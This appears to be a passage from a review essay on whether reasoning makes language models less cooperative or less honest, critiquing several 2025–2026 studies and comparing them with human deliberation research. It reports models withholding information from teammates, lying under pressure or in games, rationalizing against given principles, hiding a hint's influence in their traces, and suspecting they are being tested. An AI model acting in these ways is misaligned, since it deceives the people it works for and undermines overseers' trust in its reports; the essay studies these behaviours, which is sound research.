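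*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between models in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 and 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. Four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4. DeepSeek-V3, which mostly defected in Li and Shirado's games, contributed 14.3.

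The researchers also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6. Strong cooperation and free riding both became more common as effort increased. At high effort, 66 percent of contributions were at least 15 tokens and 30 percent were five or fewer.

Earnings at high effort were only 37 tokens a round. Contributions of that size should have produced about 47.5, so punishment among the copies must have destroyed roughly ten tokens per copy each round. However, the high-effort result may come from a single game. Each of its percentages corresponds to a whole number of decisions out of 105, the total in one game, while the percentages for low and medium effort are consistent with five games but not with a single game.

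Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including two with their thinking switched on and off. Ten of the games measured cooperation, usually over ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows these results alongside the earlier comparisons of a model with itself, as the percentage of cooperative choices or, for o3-mini, the share of tokens contributed.

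| Model and settings | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no steps and 15 steps | One-shot public goods game | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | One-shot public goods game | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini, low and high effort | Public goods game with sanctions | 46% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
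| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |

The last two differences have margins of error of about five and four points, so an effect close to the size of GPT-4o's would have shown up. But even with thinking off, the models wrote visible text while choosing, so these comparisons may be between some reasoning and more reasoning.

The type of game also matters. Cooperating can be in a player's own interest when the game is repeated, so a model that calculates its own best result may still cooperate. The near-zero effects of reasoning in Affonso's games are therefore consistent with the fall in GPT-4o's one-shot cooperation, but they are evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes language models uncooperative.

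### Differences between developers and generations

Cooperation in Affonso's games ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that cooperation varied more with a model's developer than with its reasoning capability, size or generation, but reports only averages and ranges, with no formal test.

In a calculation from the 25 models' cooperation rates, the developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variation, and whether Affonso classed a model as "thinking" accounts for about 1 percent. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 percent on average, so the 40 percent is weaker evidence of a developer effect than it looks. The 1 percent is unreliable because Affonso classed only three models as thinking. Gemini 3 was not among them, although other researchers treat it as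 a reasoning model.

The models also faced different opponents. Affonso tested the most capable ones only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the smaller ones also played each other. Most models responded to their opponents' moves. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. Its opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had done so in 50 percent. Part of the gap between these two models may therefore come from their opponents, although the opponents were also reacting to them.

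Changes in cooperation between model generations are hard to attribute to reasoning, because they went in opposite directions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3.

The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash is far lower than in Li and Shirado's two-option games, where the same model cooperated in 96 and 100 percent of trials. Even in the first round of Affonso's games, before any opponent had moved, it cooperated only 12.8 percent of the time. Affonso randomized the names and order of the options, so a preference for the first option could explain much of the difference, although the games differed in other ways too. One result from one prompt is a poor guide to how cooperative a model is.

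In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Each model played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents, some generous and some exploitative. The researchers also gave the models the opponent's supposed reputation and showed them a face that reacted to each round.

These newer reasoning models cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds. In an earlier run of the experiment, Claude 3.5 had cooperated in 57 percent and GPT-4o in 43 percent, so cooperation did not generally decline. The reasoning models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous opponents and 18 percent with exploitative ones.

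Defecting in the last round earns more, and the opponent can no longer retaliate. Against generous opponents, Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated in that round in all 90 games, Gemini 3 in 55 and GPT 5.2 in none. In the human experiment on which this one was based, people cooperated in about half of such games. All three models used high reasoning settings or above, so extensive reasoning does not by itself lead a model to exploit a generous partner when it can do so safely.

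De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two generations of models differ in training data, size, safety tuning and the use of human feedback, as well as in reasoning. The procedure also differed, because they asked the newer models to explain every decision but asked the earlier models for explanations only in a separate set of games.

The researchers tested the newer models with less thinking only in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. With full thinking, the models cooperated every time. With minimal thinking, they defected only once across 18 games per model, when Claude 4.6 Sonnet tried to pressure an opponent who kept defecting. The earlier generation had cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, so the improvement seems to come largely from training and not from the amount of thinking during the game. But cooperating in the harmony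 game requires no sacrifice. To find out whether more thinking makes a model less willing to give something up, the researchers would have had to vary the amount of thinking in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Reasoning about a long history

When models play for hundreds of rounds, reasoning may affect how they respond to old defections. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to aim for long-term rewards and told them that another round would very probably follow. They varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80.

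Showing models more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 percent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher.

A long record still includes an early defection and the retaliation for it many rounds later. When the researchers replaced the record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the text was not the main problem. When they did not ask the same models to reason step by step, cooperation generally fell more slowly as the record grew, which suggests that reasoning can make a model give more weight to past defections.

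What a model reasons about also seems to affect how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues trained another of the models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games. The model can't have just memorized which option to pick, because all the examples came from the public goods game and the improvement carried over to games with different names for the options. But 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so it may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

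### What defection means when a prompt mentions only points

Li and Shirado told the model how players earned points and that everything else was uncertain, including which strategies were preferable. They did not tell it to earn as much as possible, help the group or act as a person would. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also deliberately left out any goal. A student who keeps $4 in a laboratory experiment can spend it, but o1 could not spend its 100 points, and nobody lost anything when it kept them in a one-shot game.

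A model that keeps its points may be treating the game as an exam question. The textbook answer is that a player who wants the most points should defect in a one-shot public goods game, and a model trained to find correct answers may be giving that answer. It may instead tend to put its own payoff first, which would be closer to greed and should also appear when the instructions set a different goal. Cooperation is just as ambiguous, because it need not mean that a model gives any weight to the other players' points. Li and Shirado suggest that models contribute spontaneously because developers use human feedback to train them toward prosocial answers.

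An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by varying both the stated goal and the amount of reasoning. If reasoning only helps a model pursue the goal it has assumed, more reasoning should raise cooperation under instructions to maximize the group's total payoff and lower it under instructions to maximize an individual's total payoff. If reasoning makes models selfish, cooperation should fall in both cases.

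In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. To complete tasks, the copies needed information that other copies held, and sharing it cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent as many tasks as a program that always asked for and shared information. The weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. The researchers did not switch reasoning on and off. Since all three are reasoning models, reasoning alone can't explain the differences between them.

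The researchers then automated half of the exchange to find out whether a model was unable or unwilling to cooperate. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 percent, so it was failing to share information. Withholding the information earned it nothing, which makes calculated greed an unlikely explanation.

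The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. It answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests. It may have had trouble handling so many automatic requests, so the drop doesn't show that it was unwilling to share.

Yadav and colleagues also tried paying a small bonus for each truthful answer. The bonus improved the results of models that had withheld information, even though the instructions already told them to cooperate. Telling a model to pursue a group goal may therefore not be enough to stop it from giving extra weight to its own payoff.

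## Honesty and rationalization in language models that reason

A model that withholds information from its teammates in a game may still advise a person to tell the truth. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning changes such advice. They gave language models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. Some dilemmas came from a new dataset, DoubleBind, and others from an existing one, DailyDilemmas, to which the researchers added such losses.

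The model had to choose between two options, A and B, which the researchers had already classed as honest or deceptive. In one condition, they forced an immediate answer by reading the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" right after the dilemma. In the other, the model reasoned first, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no stated length.

The main experiment compared each of six openly available models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with itself, answering at once and after reasoning, so differences in training can't explain the results. When forced to answer at once, the models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time, and less often when it required a greater sacrifice. They favored it more often after reasoning, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model from Google, also became more honest with reasoning, but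 setting its reasoning to low, medium or high made almost no difference.

The models tended to favor whichever option came last, but this can't explain the result, because reasoning increased honesty whichever order the options came in. Yuan and colleagues contrast their finding with the deception games in which Capraro and colleagues found that people were more honest under time pressure. The human evidence on cheating is more mixed than that comparison suggests.

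### Whether the arguments make the difference

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the content of a model's reasoning can't be all that matters in whether it recommends honesty. If a model worked out good reasons for honesty and then followed them, a reader of the reasoning should be able to tell which option it will recommend. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning traces from the largest Gemma model, half of which ended in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones. They cut each trace just before it revealed the decision, which left an average of 996 words. Gemini identified about 97 percent of the honest endings but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones.

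They understate how much the traces reveal when they describe the 53 percent as no better than chance. Given 100 deceptive traces and 100 honest ones, the rater would predict deception for 53 of the deceptive traces and three of the honest ones, so 53 of its 56 predictions of deception, or 95 percent, would be right. About half of the deceptive traces seem to give clear signs that they will end in deception, while the rest look like traces that end in honesty.

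The researchers could not cut the other models' traces as cleanly, so they kept the first 1,000 words. The rater identified 81 percent of deceptive endings and 99 percent of honest ones for Qwen, and 73 percent and 93 percent for Olmo. Many of these shortened traces probably still revealed the decision.

In one published trace, a model unexpectedly recommends deception. A babysitter has fed a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. The model lists the advantages and drawbacks of each answer at length, without clearly favoring either. It then recommends that the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich, which would spare the child a punishment and protect a job paying $300 an hour. The labels "honest" and "deceptive" are rough here, because the deceptive answer partly protects the child, while the honest one lets the babysitter shift the blame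 onto the child, as the model notes in the trace.

Different models also changed their answers on different dilemmas. For each model, Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas in which it recommended deception immediately but honesty after reasoning. On average, only 17 percent of the dilemmas on either of two models' lists appeared on both. If models changed their answers simply because some dilemmas offered better arguments for honesty, we would expect more overlap.

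### The stability account

Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as points in a space. On this account, honest answers occupy a large region of the space and deceptive answers occupy small ones. Each sentence of reasoning moves the model to a new point. It therefore easily leaves a deceptive region and then tends to stay in the honest one, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

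The researchers tested this by rewording the dilemmas, having the models reason again from scratch, and adding random noise to the activations while the models reasoned. With each method, deceptive recommendations switched to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

However, a gap of this kind can appear just because honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice, recommends honesty in 80 of them each time, and changes its answers only by chance. If eight answers switch from deceptive to honest, eight others must switch from honest to deceptive to keep the total at 80. But eight is 40 percent of the 20 deceptive answers and only 10 percent of the 80 honest ones, so deceptive answers look four times as fragile even though the model is as honest as before. The account explains why reasoning increases honesty only if more answers switch toward honesty than away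 from it, and a difference in percentages doesn't establish that.

The noise test has a further weakness. Yuan and colleagues also added noise to forced answers, which include no reasoning text that could vary by chance, and the noise had no significant effect except in one model on one dataset. They suggest the noise had too little time to build up, since they added it only once.

Two other tests are more informative because they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. In the first, the researchers took traces in which reasoning had changed the model's original answer and made the model answer after every sentence. Runs of consecutive honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones, even in traces that ended in deception. In the second, they took the activations at the end of two traces that recommended the same option and moved gradually from one set of activations to the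 other. If an answer occupies one connected region of activation space, the model should keep giving that answer all the way along. The table shows how often the probability of that answer stayed above 50 percent.

| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs, with noise | Deceptive pairs, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
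| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

The results clearly support the account only for the last two models, since the differences for the first two are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning still tended to increase honesty in all the model families.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the account. Among the cases where reasoning changed the answer, the instruction to reason was often enough to make a model switch to honesty before it had written anything. Neither good arguments nor a long path through the space of activations can explain such a switch. The model may treat the request itself as a sign that the question is serious, much as people seem to have taken more from "use your brain" than advice on how to think.

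### Advice is different from conduct

The models in this study recommended honesty or deception to someone else, so they neither lied themselves nor risked losing a raise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that, to gain more control over the choice, they gave up measuring what a model would do under stress.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) asked models what they believed, then checked whether they said the same under pressure. About 83 percent of the models lied, and strong reasoning ability did not prevent it.

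In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play short games for points without telling them to deceive. The model chose A or B and sent the other player a message before that player chose. In the competitive version, a model could gain by misleading its opponent about its choice. Two models trained to reason, Magistral and the "thinking" version of Qwen 3 30B, misstated their choices much more often than their counterparts without that training. But when Yuan and colleagues tested a model of the same Qwen family and size, reasoning made its advice more honest.

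Eleven of the 18 models made significantly fewer misstatements when the opponent had already chosen and a false message could achieve nothing, so the misstatements were not just mistakes. But bluffing is part of such a game. An opponent who knew that a player always lied could reverse every message, so the best strategy is to mislead about half the time. None of the models misled much more often than that. Taylor and Bergen also caution that reasoning models have had more training of other kinds, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the deception.

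All four reasoning models in the study wrote longer traces before misleading messages than before accurate ones. This could mean that lying takes extra work because honesty is the default. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by telling three models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Across 210 multiple-choice questions, the three models' traces were about 1.1, 2 and 3 times as long when they played the liar as when they played the truth-teller.

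The third role, someone indifferent to the truth, complicates this result. Unlike a liar, such a person doesn't need to identify the right answer in order to avoid it, yet the traces for this role were about as long as the liar's in two models and longer in the third model. Morales and colleagues note that their results are consistent with an honest default, but that the models may also have needed more text to work out what an unusual role required. The traces include passages in which a model works this out.

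### Reasoning that serves a trained goal

A model can also use reasoning to defend a choice it would have made anyway. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some justified their actions with moral principles much loftier than the ones those actions fit. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models facing trolley dilemmas appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterward. The later explanations can't be faithful summaries of the earlier reasoning if the two give different kinds of reasons.

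In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) applied Kunda's idea of motivated reasoning to a language model and tried to produce such reasoning by giving the model a goal. In each of five settings, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to reason before answering and rewarded it for a particular behavior. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it chose between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and they rewarded a different choice in each.

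The researchers then gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behavior. For example, a model that had learned to choose immediate rewards received principles favoring long-term benefit. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly distorted them in its reasoning to fit what it had learned. It justified choosing an immediate reward by saying that it might not need the larger one in a year. In another case, it argued that writing a racist essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

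The strongest evidence comes from the two settings in which models had learned opposite preferences. The model that had learned to play safe produced arguments for caution from principles that favored risk, while the one that had learned to take risks did the opposite. The merits of the two options can't explain both results. These settings also show that the reasoning need not be unethical, since there is nothing wrong with preferring a safe investment.

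To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also scored 50 examples from a late round of training in one setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they split the scale into low and high scores, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they split it. This agreement is good, but they checked it in only one of the five settings. A judge could also treat any violation of the principles as a sign of motivated reasoning. The scores would then rise with disobedience even if the quality of the reasoning stayed the same.

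The prompts also encouraged rationalization. Outside the harmful-request setting, they told the model to state the answer it thought correct before going through the principles, so the reasoning that followed was bound to look like a defense of that answer. The model complied more often when the prompts only told it to follow the principles. Even then, in most settings compliance fell and motivated reasoning rose during training, though less steadily. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary from run to run.

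Motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning, where the trace leaves out or misrepresents what produced the answer. A trace can accurately record a biased process, so reading it may not reveal the bias. Biased reasoning can also persuade a model that monitors another model's conduct.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's reasoning only defends an answer it was already going to give, its activations might show signs of that answer before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three small models answering multiple-choice questions on science, algebra and general knowledge. The models answered each question once without a hint and once with a hint that favored one option. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a tag marking one option as correct.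 Mirtaheri and Belkin classified the responses as follows.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A different option | The hinted option | Motivated |
| The hinted option | The hinted option | Aligned |
| A different option | The same as without the hint | Resistant |

Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted option, so a reader who sees only the hinted version has to judge from the trace whether the hint changed the answer. For two of the hint types, the researchers kept only traces that did not mention the hint. They then trained probes, small programs that predict a response's class from the model's activations.

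A probe's accuracy here is how often it ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would score 50 percent. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning scored between 65 and 82 percent at distinguishing motivated responses from all others. These early probes separated motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace. Probes applied after the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly better for the Llama model.

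In one set of Qwen's responses, the researchers also tested whether a probe could identify the hinted option at different points in the trace. The probe was 99 percent accurate at the start and 95 percent at the end, but did little better than guessing in the middle. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, without mentioning it.

The early probes may have detected that the model was uncertain of the answer, which should make it more susceptible to hints. They therefore don't prove that it had already chosen its answer. Changing an answer because an expert disagrees can also be sensible, and the fault is then in presenting the new answer as the result of independent reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes rely on, or whether the method would work without explicit hints. They also did not test moral choices.

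### When reasoning favors honesty

Reasoning may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which would explain why it made advice more honest in one study but helped a model evade its principles in the other. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested already favored honesty in most dilemmas, and nobody had trained them to recommend deception. Howe and Carroll, however, had rewarded their model for the behavior that the principles later ruled out.

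The bluffing games fit this idea less well, unless winning points counts as a goal that the prompt supplied. As in the cooperation games, it is hard to know how a model interprets its task when the prompt mentions little besides points.

Neither study can confirm the idea, because neither varied both training and the amount of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues varied only how much the models reasoned. Howe and Carroll varied the training but had the model reason every time, so it might have violated its principles just as often if it had answered immediately. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a model to recommend deception and then vary how long it reasons. Longer reasoning should bring back some honest answers if they are stable by nature, but it should make deceptive recommendations more common if training determines which answers are stable.

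## Whether human deliberation is a useful analogy for model reasoning

Li and Shirado named their paper after the 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak because language models seemed to show the same pattern as people. Yuan and colleagues concluded that reasoning affects honesty in models and people in opposite ways. Both papers treat a model's reasoning trace as the counterpart of human deliberation. Written out in full, the analogy is an argument with three premises:

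1. Before they think, people are inclined to cooperate and tell the truth.
2. Thinking leads them away from this, because it shows them what they could gain or supplies an excuse for taking it.
3. Language models have a similar inclination, and a longer trace affects them as longer thinking affects people.

If deliberation makes people less cooperative and less honest, and reasoning traces work like human thinking, we should expect reasoning to make models less cooperative and less honest too. If the claims about people are false, there is no such human pattern for models to share. If they are true but traces work differently from human thinking, a similar result in people and models may be a coincidence.

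### The human evidence behind the comparisons

Li and Shirado mention that researchers still debate the 2012 result. On this debate, they cite Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, which supported the result, and *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, which found more selfish choices under extreme time pressure. They don't cite the replication in 21 laboratories or the larger meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues. That later evidence suggests that, without the emotion instructions, intuition raises cooperation by only one or two percentage points. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, o1 cooperated 76 percentage points less often than GPT-4o. People who had to wait and think still gave about half their money, so deliberation in people and reasoning in models are alike at most in the direction of their effect.

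Yuan and colleagues write that people "tend to become less honest given time to deliberate". They cite Capraro's 2017 deception game and a later one by Capraro and colleagues, who open their abstract by noting that earlier experiments had found mixed results. Yuan and colleagues do not cite the meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues, in which intuition increased lying when the victim was abstract, or the replications in which time pressure did not affect reported die rolls. They also cite Greene and Paxton's brain scans as a sign that deception takes deliberation, but the likely cheaters in that study also showed extra activity when they refrained from cheating.

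The dilemma about the manager's praise has a concrete victim, a teammate who loses the credit for an analysis. Köbis and colleagues found no clear effect of intuition in either direction when the victim was concrete. So although reasoning made the models' advice more honest, we don't know whether people would differ from them in such cases.

Each paper could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether models resemble people by citing different human studies. In Shalvi's 2012 experiments, people cheated less when they were not rushed, so Yuan's models would have seemed similar to those participants. If Li and Shirado had used the self-control account, they would have reported a contrast between models and people.

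It is also unclear whether GPT-4o, when it answers immediately, resembles a hurried person or one deciding in the ordinary way. Köbis and colleagues compared intuitive conditions with ordinary ones and left out experiments that encouraged extra deliberation, so their results concern people who think less than usual. A model that must reason for 64 sentences may have no counterpart in the human experiments.

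### Differences between people and models

The claim that people and models both have a learned default holds up fairly well. Li and Shirado think training made GPT-4o generous, and they compare that training to the way small children learn cooperative norms. Morales and colleagues suggest that models may need longer reasoning traces to play a liar because they have to depart from a trained disposition to be helpful, honest and harmless.

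A developer can choose a model's habits and change them in the next version. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 percent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, even without reasoning, so language models don't all cooperate by default. Yuan and colleagues tested only models already trained to follow instructions, and they leave open whether that training makes deceptive answers unstable. Repeating their experiment on models without this training would help answer the question.

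Models also have no obvious payoff or self-image to protect, so they lack the usual human motive for finding excuses. Howe and Carroll nevertheless produced something like motivated reasoning by rewarding a small model for particular choices. A model may therefore distort principles because of its past training, in which case research on how people protect their self-image would be a poor guide to when models do this.

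In many dual-process theories, deliberation (System 2) can check what intuition proposes. A language model uses one network to write both its reasoning and its answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, conclude that a model's step-by-step reasoning is just more generated text, not a System 2 that checks it. This seems too strong, because a network can correct its own earlier output, as when a model writes out the equations for the bat-and-ball problem and abandons its first answer. Some theories of human choice also need only one process, so the model's reliance on one network is a problem for the analogy only if human thinking involves two processes.

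However, a trace can help a model even when it contains no reasons. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless tokens, put in place of reasoning steps, improved models' performance. More tokens mean more computation, whatever they contain. Isler and Yilmaz's participants had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each answer and gained nothing comparable from the delay.

Reasoning models also differ from people in that their training rewards reasoning. Li and Shirado note that AI reasoning techniques partly go back to programs that beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited this approach. This is speculative, since writing out intermediate steps doesn't require an opponent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on still cooperated in 93 percent of public goods games. A simpler explanation is that some reasoning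 models treat the game as an exam question.

The style of a trace may matter as well as its length. For *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote an intuitive and an analytical answer to each of 2,000 questions, with help from GPT-4o. The analytical answers were much longer at first, so the researchers adjusted both kinds to an average of 82 to 84 tokens. They then trained two small models to prefer one kind or the other. The analytical models did better at arithmetic, and the intuitive models did better on common-sense questions. The analytical models still wrote longer answers on the tests, so the experiment did not fully separate style from length. But it suggests that asking a model for more reasoning may also change the kind of reasoning it does.

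When people think for longer, the passing time can itself affect their decisions. A responder's anger at a low offer may fade in ten minutes, and a ten-second deadline can cause stress. A model has no anger that cools while it writes, and the offer in its input stays the same after 1,000 words of reasoning. In Li and Shirado's games, o1 took an average of 25.9 seconds to respond and GPT-4o took 1.9. These response times are a poor measure of thinking, although they resemble those from a time-pressure experiment. Morales and colleagues cite a study in which response time correlated almost perfectly with the number of tokens for models on the researchers' own computers, but only weakly (0.37) for GPT-4o on its developer's servers.

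The models' training text may also include studies of these very games. Li and Shirado did not tell models that their repeated game would continue, partly because the models might have been trained on text describing the benefits of cooperation in such games. The same concern applies to their one-shot game, which copies the 2012 experiment. After some reasoning, a model might identify the game and draw on the textbook answer, or even on the claim that calculation makes people greedy. The human studies could then have contributed to the resemblance between people and models. Models may also detect that they are being tested. One of Morales's traces, from a model instructed to lie, includes speculation about whether this was a test of its safety guidelines.

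Finally, 100 trials with GPT-4o all test the same model, whereas a study of 100 people tests 100 different individuals. A researcher could run 50,000 trials on a model and measure even a tiny effect precisely, but the result would apply to that model's answers to one prompt and could still be wrong about every other model.

### Deliberation as a long chain of thought

Some of these differences matter less if people work somewhat like language models. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that the human brain contains something like a language model, trained on the surrounding culture. In their theory, a person facing a choice implicitly asks what someone like her does in that situation, and acts on the answer that best completes the pattern. The theory doesn't require people to maximize a payoff, so a model's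 lack of one would not distinguish it from people.

In this theory, intuition is an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and deliberation is a long chain from the same network. Holding digits in memory impairs deliberation because rehearsing them keeps interrupting the chain. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" is a likely continuation of the question, while "5 cents" becomes likely only after a few steps of algebra. People often sense a conflict in such problems even when they give the wrong answer. Leibo and colleagues explain this as the network assigning substantial probability to several incompatible answers.

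Leibo and colleagues also explain why thinking longer can increase bias. Suppose that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. A supporter of the ban notices that 200 is more than 80 and is pleased. Then she works out the proportions, 67 percent and 80 percent, which favor the cities without a ban. She looks for a flaw and decides the two groups of cities probably differed from the start. The objection is reasonable, but she would not have looked for it if the proportions had favored the ban. Leibo and colleagues invented a similar chain of thought to illustrate their theory.

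The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network. Reasoning can cancel an explicit norm. For example, someone who feels obliged to give to the distant poor may reflect that much richer people give nothing and conclude that she has no duty to give either. But Leibo and colleagues hold that people cannot reason their way out of an implicit norm, which changes only through further repetition.

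This view conflicts with the social heuristics hypothesis, in which deliberation overrides a cooperative habit. The small pooled effects on cooperation fit Leibo's view, as does Bago and colleagues' finding that people usually gave the same answer before and after reflection. GPT-4o's results fit it badly, because the model's habit of cooperating presumably came from training, yet adding reasoning steps sharply reduced its cooperation. Leibo and colleagues could reply that training also built in the textbook argument for defecting, and that the reasoning steps brought it up. But the theory would then fit either result unless the researchers could say beforehand which norm was stronger.

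Leibo and colleagues say that their theory captures the difference between fast and slow thinking "by construction". They therefore assume that deliberation resembles a chain of thought, so their theory can't be evidence for the resemblance. They also cite independent evidence that language models predict activity in the brain's language network well, but it comes from people understanding sentences, not deciding whether to share money.

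### Thinking time and trace length

Other researchers have compared how long people think with how much models write. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a model's trace predicted people's response times, both for individual problems and for whole types of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that this comparison covered seven tasks, mainly with DeepSeek-R1, and that five other models gave similar results. The 2026 paper found a similar match in abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation of some facts).

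Critics doubt that this match shows any similarity in how people and models reason, and one of them, Hu, questions whether a trace measures effort at all. Supporters can accept much of this criticism. The study of abductive reasoning describes the match as an observed regularity that may come from similar constraints, and it doesn't claim a shared mechanism.

The match also has limits. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts for 50 items in tasks with invented words and found no general correspondence, although o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that when they get a problem wrong, models tend to have written more and people tend to have spent less time. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing how much a model could reason did not change how closely its effort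 matched people's.

Even if the length of models' reasoning traces perfectly matched human response times, that would not show whether thinking makes people or models kinder. A hard puzzle takes longer because there is more to work out, but Krajbich and colleagues showed that a slow choice in a public goods game may just be a close one. A long trace might likewise show that a model found a choice close, but not which way reasoning had moved that choice.

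### Reasoning that produces justifications

According to Chuma and colleagues, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reason evolved to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade other people, not to find the truth alone. Mercier and Sperber reject the idea that a careful System 2 corrects a careless System 1. In their view, reasoning is itself a kind of intuition about reasons, and many of the biases that people blame on intuition come from reasoning.

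Mercier and Sperber point out that people often reason better in an argument than in a test. For example, if rain always makes the ground wet and the ground is dry, we can infer that it has not rained. According to Leibo and colleagues, people often fail to make this kind of inference in abstract laboratory tasks but commonly make and understand it when they argue.

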